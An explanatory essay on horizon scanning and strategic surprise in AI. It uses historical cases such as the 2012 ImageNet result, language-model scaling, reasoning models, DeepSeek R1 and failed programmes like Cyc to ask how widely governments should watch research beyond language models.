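# Horizon scanning for artificial intelligence and the risk of surprise from neglected research fields

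## What horizon scanning, foresight and strategic surprise mean

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. Public health agencies scan for disease outbreaks, companies scan for new competitors, and conservation scientists publish a yearly list of emerging issues that could affect wildlife. The aim is to notice developments while they are still small, so that the people who have to deal with them have time to prepare.

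Horizon scanning in artificial intelligence (AI) tries to identify lines of research that could produce an advance that decision-makers have not prepared for. Most of the money and people in AI now go to large language models (LLMs), which are large neural networks that developers train to predict text and often train further to reason, use tools and handle images or sound. (A neural network is a program with many numbers that are adjusted as it trains on examples.) Language models and the systems built on them are therefore the field's *dominant approach*.

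AI also has many *subfields*, bodies of research with their own methods, problems and communities. Examples include robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A subfield can contribute to the dominant approach as well as compete with it. For example, developers of language models also use reinforcement learning. Within a subfield, analysts often look at *research clusters*, groups of papers that share citations or vocabulary and that they treat as one topic.

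A *route* is a technical approach that could lead to much more capable AI, whether or not it is the dominant one. People usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ so much that a date for AGI means little without one. A route that few people watch could in principle advance a long way before a government hears about it, though it takes evidence to establish how often that happens.

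### Foresight, scanning, forecasts and scenarios

Strategic foresight, the broadest of these terms, means organised thinking about several possible futures in order to make better decisions now. Horizon scanning is the part of foresight that involves searching, and people use its findings to make forecasts and scenarios.

Suppose a ministry plans on the assumption that advanced AI will always need enormous data centres. It therefore expects to spot any rival project by its electricity use, and expects restrictions on advanced chip sales to slow that project down. Its horizon-scanning team, reading well outside its usual sources, finds four papers from three small university groups. Each paper describes a new way of training neural networks that does as well as ordinary training on a small image-recognition test, using a hundredth of the computation. Finding those papers is horizon scanning,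 even though nobody yet knows whether the method would work on anything larger.

A *forecast* states how likely a defined event is by a given date. The ministry's analysts might give a 5 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, somebody uses the method to train a system that equals the leading language models on a named set of tests. They can later check the forecast against what happened. A *scenario* describes one possible future in detail, without claiming that it is the most likely, so analysts cannot score it in the same way. One scenario might describe 2032 with capable AI developed in rented offices, chip restrictions that have little effect, and inspectors who do not know where to look. It helps the ministry see which of today's policies would fail. Foresight includes all of this and the decision that follows, such as paying a laboratory to try the method at ten times the scale.

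Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, draw a similar boundary. They describe horizon scanning as mainly retrieving, sorting and organising information, with decisions about what to act on typically coming later, helped by tools such as scenario planning. They also separate two kinds of scanning. Exploratory scanning searches many sources for the first signs of something new, which is how the ministry found its four papers. Issue-centred scanning follows an issue already on the list, looking for signs that confirm or deny it. For example, the ministry might now watch for a fifth paper that repeats the result, from a group with no ties to the other three. An event like this, chosen in advance because it would change the assessment, is an *indicator*.

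Wintle and colleagues also cite Schultz's point that horizon scanning is awkward for governments that say they base policy on evidence, because it looks for issues on which definitive evidence may not exist yet.

### Weak signals

The four papers are a *weak signal*, an early and ambiguous sign of a change that may become important. The idea goes back to the management scholar Igor Ansoff, who wanted to explain why companies with modern forecasting and planning systems were still caught by surprise. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) points out that most of the firms caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the 1970s had such systems, although commentators had blamed the lack of them for the crises that overtook one company after another from the early 1950s.

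Those systems extended past trends into the future. They needed a lot of data, which arrives late when the future breaks with the past. Ansoff saw that a firm that waits until it knows enough to plan properly will increasingly be surprised by crises, while a firm that accepts vague information cannot plan thoroughly, because it does not yet know what it is planning for. The ministry faces the same trade-off. If it waits until somebody has trained a full-sized system by the new method, its chip restrictions will already have failed. But if it rewrites the restrictions because of four papers, it will probably have ruined a working policy over a method that never worked on anything larger than small images.

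He proposed that a firm match the size of its response to how much it knows. He distinguished five stages of knowledge. In the first, the firm has only a vague sense that a threat or opportunity is developing. It then learns the source, the particular shape, which response would work, and finally what that response would achieve. In the early stages the firm monitors and takes cheap steps that keep its options open, and it commits more as the signal strengthens.

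A standard rule from decision theory shows why this makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the development proves important, *L* the loss that a response would avert in that case, and *C* the cost of the response. The response is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is £100 million and *p* is 2 per cent, a response that costs more than £2 million is not worthwhile, but a £200,000 study that leaves the ministry able to avert the loss later is. A £40 million overhaul of policy is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 40 per cent.

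The scheme is hard to apply because somebody has to judge how strong a signal is, and the worth of any single signal becomes clear only in hindsight. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, observe that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020), in *Contextualising weak signals*, object to the usual picture of a signal that grows in a straight line from embryo to full-blown trend, because it leaves out the observer's position. This objection applies to AI, where the few dozen people who work on the new training method would see the four papers as ordinary news and only an outsider would call them a weak signal. *What is a weak signal*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, says the specific aim of collecting such signals is to imagine different futures and challenge assumptions. That aim depends much less on any one signal proving important.

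### Why surprise happens despite warning

The classic studies of military surprise found that the relevant information was often available beforehand, so better scanning alone may not prevent surprise.

In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined the Japanese attack of December 1941 on the American fleet in Hawaii. Several government agencies held pieces of the evidence, but nobody at the centre put them together. Some pieces were lost in what she called noise, the mass of signals that pointed instead to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some pieces, and security rules kept others from being shared. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier signs of an impending attack had worked like false alarms and lowered America's guard, and planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

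In his foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling located the danger in a "poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. In a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he also listed causes that no amount of intelligence gathering would remove. Everyone assumes that somebody else is taking care of the problem. Officials procrastinate, or disagree among themselves until the chance to act has passed. Individuals cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure that it is the occasion, which is usually too late.

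In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts examined Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and concluded that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings that intelligence services have usually given them. He also argued that surprise comes in degrees, though it is often treated as all or nothing.

Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, studied the attack that Egypt and Syria launched on Israel in October 1973. He found no necessary link between the amount of information available and the prevention of surprise, and he advised armies to plan as if they would get no warning. He did think that the lessons of past cases could reduce the effects of surprise. The pattern seems to persist, as an analysis in Military Strategy Magazine found that the Hamas raid of 7 October 2023 generally conforms to it, though the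 full record may take decades to come out. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise, because adequate data will often be missing and people will still misread or politicise what they have.

Deception carries over least from war to research, since an attacker hides his plans and university scientists generally publish theirs. Disbelief carries over very well and is often reasonable. An adviser who has watched ten rival methods fail to catch up with the dominant approach has good reason to dismiss an eleventh.

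Ansoff's later work described three filters that information must pass before anyone acts on it, and any of them could stop the ministry's four papers. The surveillance filter lets through only what the chosen scanning methods can detect, so scanners who read only papers from the largest conferences would miss these four. The mentality filter lets through what the recipients find believable. The power filter lets through what those in charge allow to influence decisions, and the official who designed the chip restrictions may not want to hear that they have a gap.

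### Strategic technological surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a white paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, adapts the idea of *strategic surprise* to technology. To count as a strategic surprise under its definition, a technological development must significantly and unexpectedly upset the assumptions at the core of people's plans, change a strategic domain such as defence or the economy, and for those reasons call for a major response. Military surprise normally involves a perpetrator with a plan, but technological surprise can occur without either.

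The ministry's training method would meet the definition if it worked at full scale, because it would disprove the assumption about data centres, allow many more groups to build advanced AI, and require new government controls. The last condition is odd, because a government that ignores an important advance has not suffered a strategic surprise under this definition, at least until the consequences force it to respond. Langan Riekhof and Lin partly concede this when they call the strategic label somewhat discretionary.

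They sort such surprises into six categories that follow the life of a technology. *Emergence* is the appearance of revolutionary science. Their counterfactual example is cold fusion, which would have upended both physics and energy production if it had worked. The cheap training method would be an AI equivalent. They regard these cases as rare and caution that a breakthrough is hard to tell from an error when it is first discovered.

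In a surprise of *timing*, something people expected happens sooner than they expected. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years ahead of American intelligence estimates. A robot that can clean any kitchen would be a timing surprise if it went on sale in 2028 in a country whose labour planners had expected it in the 2040s.

*Novel application* means finding an unintended use for a technology, as soldiers in Ukraine did with hobby drones. In AI, the software that lets film-makers synthesise a face or a voice also lets propagandists fake a politician's speech. *Diffusion* means surprise at how quickly and widely a technology spreads. Most American households waited almost 70 years after Edison's light bulb for electric light, whereas language models spread so fast that many schools were writing rules about them after pupils had begun to hand in work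 the models had written.

*Delayed effects* may take decades to show, as the cancers from asbestos did. Suppose law firms and software companies give their junior staff's routine work to AI. Each firm saves money, but in 2040 the country is short of experienced lawyers and engineers because nobody trained them. *Compounding effects*, which Langan Riekhof and Lin consider the hardest to forecast, depend on several developments coming together. The internet reached ordinary people only once they had personal computers, smartphones and wireless networks. Similarly, the new training method might remain a curiosity on today's chips but become important on a low-power chip designed by people in another subfield who have never heard of the method.

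The authors call the framework provisional and accept that one case can span several categories. They think open innovation and the amount of information in circulation have made the emergence of a technology less likely to surprise, and that unplanned uses and long-term disruption may be the greater risk. If so, the ministry should spend less on following obscure laboratories and more on studying how people use the AI they already have. But the authors also observe that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning, and that the difficulty lies in sorting through it all. This is an argument against that shift, because open research helps a government only if somebody reads it.

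### Surprise is relative to a person

All of these categories depend on someone being surprised. For Langan Riekhof and Lin, that person must be a decision-maker responsible for policy on the matter. They illustrate the gap between officials and specialists with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release in early 2025 shocked the American policy community but not most AI researchers. Decision-makers can be surprised even by something they have heard about. The warning may have come too early, seemed too improbable, arrived when they had more urgent business, or failed to suit their agenda.

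A scan's usefulness therefore depends on who is surprised. If specialists expect an advance but ministers do not, somebody has to find out what the specialists know and explain it to ministers. When even the specialists are surprised, reading their papers a year earlier would have helped very little. The better protection then is preparation that does not depend on warning, which Handel urged on armies.

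### Misses, false alarms and lead time

A scan can fail to flag something that becomes important (a *miss*) or flag something that does not (a *false alarm*). It is easy to avoid either error by making more of the other. Suppose there are 200 small lines of AI research, of which four will matter greatly within ten years. A strict scan flags 10 lines and catches two of the four, so it has two misses and eight false alarms. A generous scan flags 60 and catches all four, but has 56 false alarms.

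Which is better depends on what happens to a flag. 56 false alarms are tolerable if each takes an analyst an afternoon's reading, but disastrous if each goes to the minister, because people who have heard many false alarms stop listening, as the Americans did before Pearl Harbor. False alarms are also hard to count. A line of research that has produced nothing after five years may produce something after fifteen, so evaluators must fix the period in advance. A warning that leads a government to prevent the danger can also look like a false alarm to outsiders.

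*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the event it warns of. Proctor (2024), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, treats warning as an explicit communication that seeks to persuade decision-makers and prompt distinct decisions. On that view, a journal paper is not yet a warning. Suppose the first paper on the new training method comes out in January 2027, a clear message reaches the ministry in January 2029, and a rival unveils a full-sized system in June 2030. The lead time is 17 months, although the evidence had been public for nearly three and a half years. If new export controls take two years to write, the warning was correct but came too late for the ministry to finish them before the system was unveiled.

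A simple tally would count that warning as a success. Nikki Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the outcomes of warning lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, which fits such cases better. Tallies of misses and false alarms are still the easiest way to compare scanning methods, but they mislead unless lead times are reported with them. A method can nearly always reduce its false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but it then loses months of warning.

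## Past surprises in AI and what could have been seen beforehand

Neural networks are the standard example of a neglected field that produced a surprise. Most AI researchers had given up on them well before 2012. That year, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin and changed the direction of the field. Later developments also upset widely held assumptions: the rapid improvement of language models between 2018 and 2022, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and the release of the Chinese model R1 in January 2025.

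Hardly anyone gave decision-makers a formal warning in these cases, so the lead times below start from the first public evidence that could have supported a warning. They are therefore upper limits.

### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned to sort patterns into classes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that networks with a single trainable layer have severe limits. For example, they cannot in general tell whether a drawn figure is in one piece. The proofs did not cover networks with several layers, which nobody yet knew how to train well. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that researchers nevertheless took the book's conclusions to apply to neural networks in general.

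Neural network research was already short of money by then. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give when the defence research agency ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Two other leading groups had left neural networks before the book came out. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence in its favour. This was weak evidence, because funders had largely stopped paying for the competitor. Any neglected field is hard to judge by its recent results for the same reason, since a field without money produces few results.

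Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. This method works backwards through a network's layers from the error in its output, calculating how a small change to each connection would alter that error. It made networks with several layers practical to train. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network designed by Yann LeCun at one point read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States.

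The same methods did badly on larger and more complex images, and the field declined again. In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, and specialists in vision and speech ignored them. Many believed that training would get stuck at a poor local minimum, a setting that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist. Researchers later found that poor local minima are rarely a problem in large networks.

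The sceptics were right about the networks of their own time. LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had 60,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the network that won in 2012 had 60 million. Nobody in the 1990s had the chips or enough labelled pictures to train a network of that size.

The computing power and data that neural networks lacked came from people who were not thinking about neural networks. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let scientists use its video-game processors for other calculations. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, started work on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far.

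Li's team turned ImageNet into a yearly contest. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was correct. The best error rate was 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached 15.3 per cent with the method described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The best conventional method had therefore not improved in a year. The winners averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent and would still have won easily. Training it took five or six days on two graphics cards.

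Signs had been public for several years. Around 2006, a group convened by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research revived interest in neural networks with many layers. In 2009 Hinton's group used such a network to set a record on a standard speech-recognition test, and Hinton told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. By 2012 companies were putting later versions of that network into Android phones. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015) adds that a neural network won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with half the error rate of human participants. Schmidhuber's group built that network, so he has an interest in how it is remembered, but the contest was public and the result was easy to check.

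Vision researchers discounted all this because most of them thought that a vision system needed careful hand design based on an understanding of the task. The leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design such a system. That objection would have applied however well the network performed. Even Li, whose photographs made the result possible, was incredulous when she first heard of it.

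The speech record gave about three years' warning, and the traffic-sign contest gave about one. In early 2012, the answer an official received would have depended heavily on whom they asked. Most vision specialists would have been wrong, while speech specialists had already begun to change their methods.

### Language models from 2018 to 2022

By 2018 neural networks were the dominant approach, but few researchers expected that making a language model bigger would alone give it a wide range of skills. They usually trained a separate system for each task, such as translation or answering questions. OpenAI, then a fairly small American laboratory, released GPT in June 2018 with 117 million parameters, GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 in mid-2020 with 175 billion. The models grew about 1,500-fold in two years with only modest changes to their design.

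Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early sign in 2017. Hestness and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell along regular curves as the amount of training data grew. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave formulas for language models in particular. One of them is

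*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, *N* is the number of parameters and *N*c is a constant fitted to the data. It holds when training data and computing power are not in short supply. A tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a fall of 16 per cent. The relationship held over roughly six orders of magnitude in model size and showed no sign of levelling off.

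The formula did not predict which skills a model would acquire. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but a version with 13 billion parameters did so correctly only about half the time. Someone who knew the smaller model's loss could have predicted the larger model's loss quite accurately without knowing that it would be able to add.

This gap helps explain why even attentive people underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from experienced forecasters. One question was about MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but a Google language model scored 50.3 per cent that month.

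Some people correctly foresaw that scaling up language models would make them more capable. OpenAI put most of its resources into scaling, and the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out the argument publicly in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020. Critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed to elementary mistakes in the models' answers. The mistakes were real, but they didn't refute the scaling argument, which was about later models. Outsiders could not easily test that argument because training a model on the scale of GPT-3 cost millions of dollars.

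Most officials and teachers noticed the progress in language models only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 34 months after the paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The underlying technology was already in use by then, and programmers had been paying for access to GPT-3 for more than two years. Much of the public surprise was about how quickly people took up a capability that already existed.

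### Reasoning models in 2024

Reasoning models came from combining language models with reinforcement learning. The language model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes many attempted solutions step by step. A program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct answers, and the process repeats over many problems. Afterwards, the model writes a long chain of working before it answers, and it generally does better when allowed to write more.

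OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying examination for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), the China analyst Matt Sheehan still called this kind of reasoning a relatively new paradigm.

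The methods behind OpenAI's reasoning models had been public for years. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google published a paper on "chain-of-thought prompting". They showed a large model a few worked solutions, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent without further training. Two months later Zelikman and colleagues published *STaR*, which trained a model on its own explanations when they had led to correct answers. This was close to the method OpenAI later used, though on a much smaller scale. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about training a system to check each line of a solution. That July Noam Brown, known for AI that beat professional poker players, announced he was joining OpenAI to generalise the methods he had used in games. Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project in November 2023 and again in July 2024.

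*STaR* appeared 30 months before OpenAI announced o1. But a warning in 2022 would have had to be vague, because the small published experiments did not show how far the method would go. Researchers also had good reasons to doubt it, since a model trained by reinforcement learning often learns to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that judges its answers, and training a model on its own output can make it worse. The decisive evidence was that performance kept improving as OpenAI used more computation, and OpenAI did not publish that until the day it announced o1. An outside reader could have foreseen the direction, but probably not the size of the improvement.

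The result also upset a planning assumption. Governments had been using training computation as a rough guide to a model's capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But reasoning models gain much of their ability from computation used after training, while they answer.

Few people had taken seriously the idea that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason, even though the field was active. Reinforcement learning had produced the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI had used a form of it to make ChatGPT more helpful.

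### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a young company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that roughly matched o1 on mathematics tests. On 27 January Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, because investors thought AI might need far fewer chips than they had supposed. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, few people in the West apart from "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of the company six months earlier.

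Many American officials had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale while export controls denied it the best chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin use DeepSeek's R1 as their model case of strategic surprise. They argue that academic papers, patents and international commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but that policymakers missed it because they did not talk often enough with the researchers who followed it. The Hoover Institution, which published their paper, describes R1 as visible for months beforehand. Yet Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that analysts widely called it a "black swan".

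Langan Riekhof and Lin also see a failure of imagination. China watchers did not consider that engineers with worse chips might work differently. DeepSeek's engineers wrote hardware-aware software, which is tailored to a chip's strengths and weaknesses. For example, storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take up, and careful scheduling reduces the time chips spend waiting for data from one another. Programmers had known such techniques for decades, but used them less while computing power was getting cheaper so fast that waiting for the next chip was easier than rewriting the program.

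The view that hardware-aware software was neglected fits general programming better than it fits AI. In 2022 Dao and colleagues at Stanford published *FlashAttention*, a method for running a central part of language models with less movement of data inside the chip, and AI developers adopted it quickly. American policymakers may well have neglected such software, but specialists had not. The University of Virginia report *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to a combination of incremental improvements and shrewd buying of hardware, and finds no single breakthrough.

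Langan Riekhof and Lin claim that most AI researchers were not shocked by DeepSeek's R1, citing Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), a collection of comments by Stanford professors. In it, Christopher Manning, who works on language models, says that R1 was no surprise to anyone actively following openly released AI. He points to the preview of R1 in November 2024 and to DeepSeek's publication of its training costs that December. But the bioengineer Russ Altman, in the same collection, calls the savings from better software "unexpected". Specialists in language models seem to have been less surprised than policymakers, but a few comments made after the event cannot support a claim about most AI researchers, especially since experts rarely like to admit that they were surprised.

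In *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss* (2025), Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek's lower training cost was unsurprising, because the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling for years. They also noted that the published cost covered only the final training run, not staff, failed experiments or equipment. DeepSeek had operated a cluster of 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and its founder complained that Chinese companies needed about four times the computing power to get comparable results. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* called the claim that R1 needed far fewer chips a distortion, and by then Nvidia's shares had more than recovered. Part of the shock therefore came from drawing the wrong conclusion from a real achievement, and better warning might have prevented that mistake.

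The lead time depends on the content of the warning. DeepSeek had been sharing its research since October 2023, so an analyst had about 15 months before R1 to tell a minister that it was a serious laboratory. No one could have warned that DeepSeek would soon match o1 until o1 appeared, four months before R1. Strong public evidence arrived with DeepSeek's November preview, two months before R1. Yejin Choi, another of the professors in the Stanford HAI collection, argues that once o1 had proved that a solution existed, others would eventually find it.

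### Which surprises came from neglected fields

Only the 2012 result clearly came from a neglected field, and it also depended on chips and photographs from outside that field. With language models, the dominant approach advanced further and faster than expected, although in 2018 only a minority of its researchers were counting on larger models for progress. Reasoning models combined the dominant approach with a large and well-funded subfield. R1 used mostly familiar methods but came from an unexpected company.

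Four cases are far too few to support a statistical conclusion, and all of them are famous because something happened. A fairer sample would also include cases in which people expected a great advance that never came.

### Programmes that did not deliver

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logic, hold conversations and translate languages. The project produced working parallel computers and trained many researchers, but the computers lacked the promised abilities. Ordinary computers also improved so quickly that there was little demand for the project's specialised machines. The government had spent roughly $400 million by the time the project ended in 1992.

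Japan's Fifth Generation computer project set off a costly false alarm. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take the lead in computing. The United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade, while Britain started the Alvey programme. Both programmes had other purposes, and some of the research they funded was useful, but Japan never took the lead that had helped to justify them.

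American companies responded by forming a research consortium, MCC, where Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984. His team wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand, for example that people who have died stay dead. Lenat hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc eventually grew to tens of millions of statements and had some commercial customers, but it never learned to read the way he had hoped.

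The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with around €600 million, most of it from the European Union. Its first leader, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's narrow scientific aims and its management, and the project then moved away from simulating a whole brain. It produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing tools. The best-known simulation from Markram's associated Swiss project, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

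These programmes had plenty of attention, so we can learn little from them about how often neglected fields succeed. They do show that money, eminent leaders and confident timelines are poor evidence that an approach will work. The informative cases for neglected fields are the ones that stayed neglected, and hardly anyone writes about those. Rosenblatt worked on one in the 1960s, alongside his perceptrons, when he tested whether brain extracts could transfer learned behaviour from one rat to another. Both lines of research fell out of favour, and memory transfer has had no revival comparable to that of neural networks.

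### Why the successes mislead

Suppose that 400 lines of research are out of favour and 20 are in favour, and that over the next 20 years four of the neglected lines and two of the favoured ones produce a major surprise. A neglected line then had a 1 per cent chance of producing a surprise, and a favoured line had a 10 per cent chance. A historian who studies only the six surprises will miss this difference and may advise governments to look to neglected fields, because two thirds of the surprises came from them. To estimate how often neglected lines succeed, a government must also count the 396 that produced no surprise.

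The same mistake can make the signs of success look more reliable than they are. Suppose all four successful lines had loyal supporters and good results on small tests, as neural networks did before 2012. If 76 of the unsuccessful lines had them too, only four of the 80 lines with those signs succeeded, or 5 per cent. That is five times the success rate of neglected lines chosen at random, and it may justify a cheap study, but 19 out of 20 such studies would still be of unsuccessful lines.

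Denicoff had seen the failures as a funder. He told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers in dropped fields say they would have succeeded with "one more year" or another million dollars. He believed that any programme makes 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years. Denicoff was defending his own profession's decisions, and neural networks contradict his rule. But his memory of the other researchers who made the same plea is still useful, because the histories leave them out.

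Hindsight makes past surprises look more predictable than they were, even when the sample is fair. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Participants who had first been told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known. Similarly, DeepSeek's earlier papers seem to point towards R1 because the reader now knows which company to look up. An analyst in 2024 had to pick it out from many other Chinese laboratories that were also publishing.

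Histories of science encourage this. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Olazaran quotes, observed that textbooks present earlier scientists as if they had always been working on the problems that later mattered. One partial remedy is to write down predictions in advance, including predictions about fields that seem hopeless, and to keep the ones that turn out wrong. Steinhardt's forecasts are valuable because they record what careful people believed in 2021, before hindsight could change how they remembered it.

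The table summarises the cases. For the three programmes that fell short, it lists the signs a sceptic could have seen, and it gives no lead time because the promised advance did not arrive.

| Case | What many people expected | Public signs to the contrary | Why people discounted them | Longest plausible lead time | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 2012 | Hand-designed vision systems would stay ahead | Speech record in 2009; traffic-sign contest in 2011 | Past failures; belief that good systems need hand design | About 3 years | Neglected field, with chips and data from elsewhere |
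| Language models, 2018–2022 | Size alone would not bring broad skills | Scaling results in 2017 and 2020; GPT-3 in 2020 | Elementary mistakes; no way to predict particular skills | 34 months | Dominant approach moving faster than expected |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | More ability would come mainly from larger training runs | Chain-of-thought prompting and *STaR* in 2022 | Small experiments; unreliable automatic judges; company secrecy | 30 months, for a vague warning | Dominant approach joined to a well-known subfield |
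| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Chip controls would keep China well behind | DeepSeek's papers from 2023; R1 preview in November 2024 | Little contact between officials and researchers | 15 months for the company; 2 to 4 months for R1 | Unexpected actor |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Japan would lead the world in reasoning computers | Rapid progress of ordinary computers | Fear of Japanese industry | None | Promoted programme that fell short |
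| Cyc, from 1984 | Hand-written knowledge would let a machine learn by reading | Missed target in the mid-1990s | Belief that it needed only more statements | None | Promoted programme that fell short |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | Scientists could soon simulate a whole human brain | Neuroscientists' open letter in 2014 | Large budget and confident leadership | None | Promoted programme that fell short of its simulation aims |

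## How widely to watch: the arguments for and against looking beyond language models

Language models played a part in three of the four surprises described above, so a ministry that watched only these models could have caught most of them. How much further it should look depends on how likely a surprise from another field is and how much an extra day of looking would help.

The case for looking further has three premises:

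- Attention follows money. Officials and journalists mostly hear about research that companies pay for, and companies now pay mainly for language models.
- Experts who trained in one approach share its blind spots, so consulting more of them does not fill the gaps.
- A different route could need different chips, data or organisations, and monitoring built around language models would then miss it.

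If these claims are true, another approach to AI could advance considerably before a government noticed it, so governments should spend part of their scanning effort outside language models.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued for breadth in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from a Washington think tank, RAND's researchers doubted that ever larger language models would lead to AGI, because the models gave wrong answers confidently and made mistakes when simple problems were reworded. Good training text was also finite, and energy costs were becoming prohibitive. The researchers wanted the United States to back a range of approaches, including neural networks with physics built in and computing inspired by the brain. Their advice was about funding,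 but watching a field costs far less than funding it, so a ministry can sensibly follow approaches it would never fund.

### How concentrated AI research has become

The fullest measurement predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) started with the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for papers not yet peer reviewed. They picked out the papers on AI and used a program to sort words that tend to occur in the same abstracts into 750 topics. They dropped 193 of these as too general or too hard to interpret.

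They then measured diversity in three ways. One of them, the Rao–Stirling index, is

*D* = the sum, over all pairs of topics *i* and *j*, of *p*i × *p*j × *d*ij

where *p*i is topic *i*'s share of the research and *d*ij is the distance between two topics, which is large when they seldom appear in the same paper. Take a field with two topics at a distance of 0.8 and 500 papers on each. Its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If the field grows until one topic has 9,000 papers and the other has 1,000, diversity drops to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.072. That is a fall of almost two thirds, yet researchers are publishing twice as many papers on the smaller topic as before.

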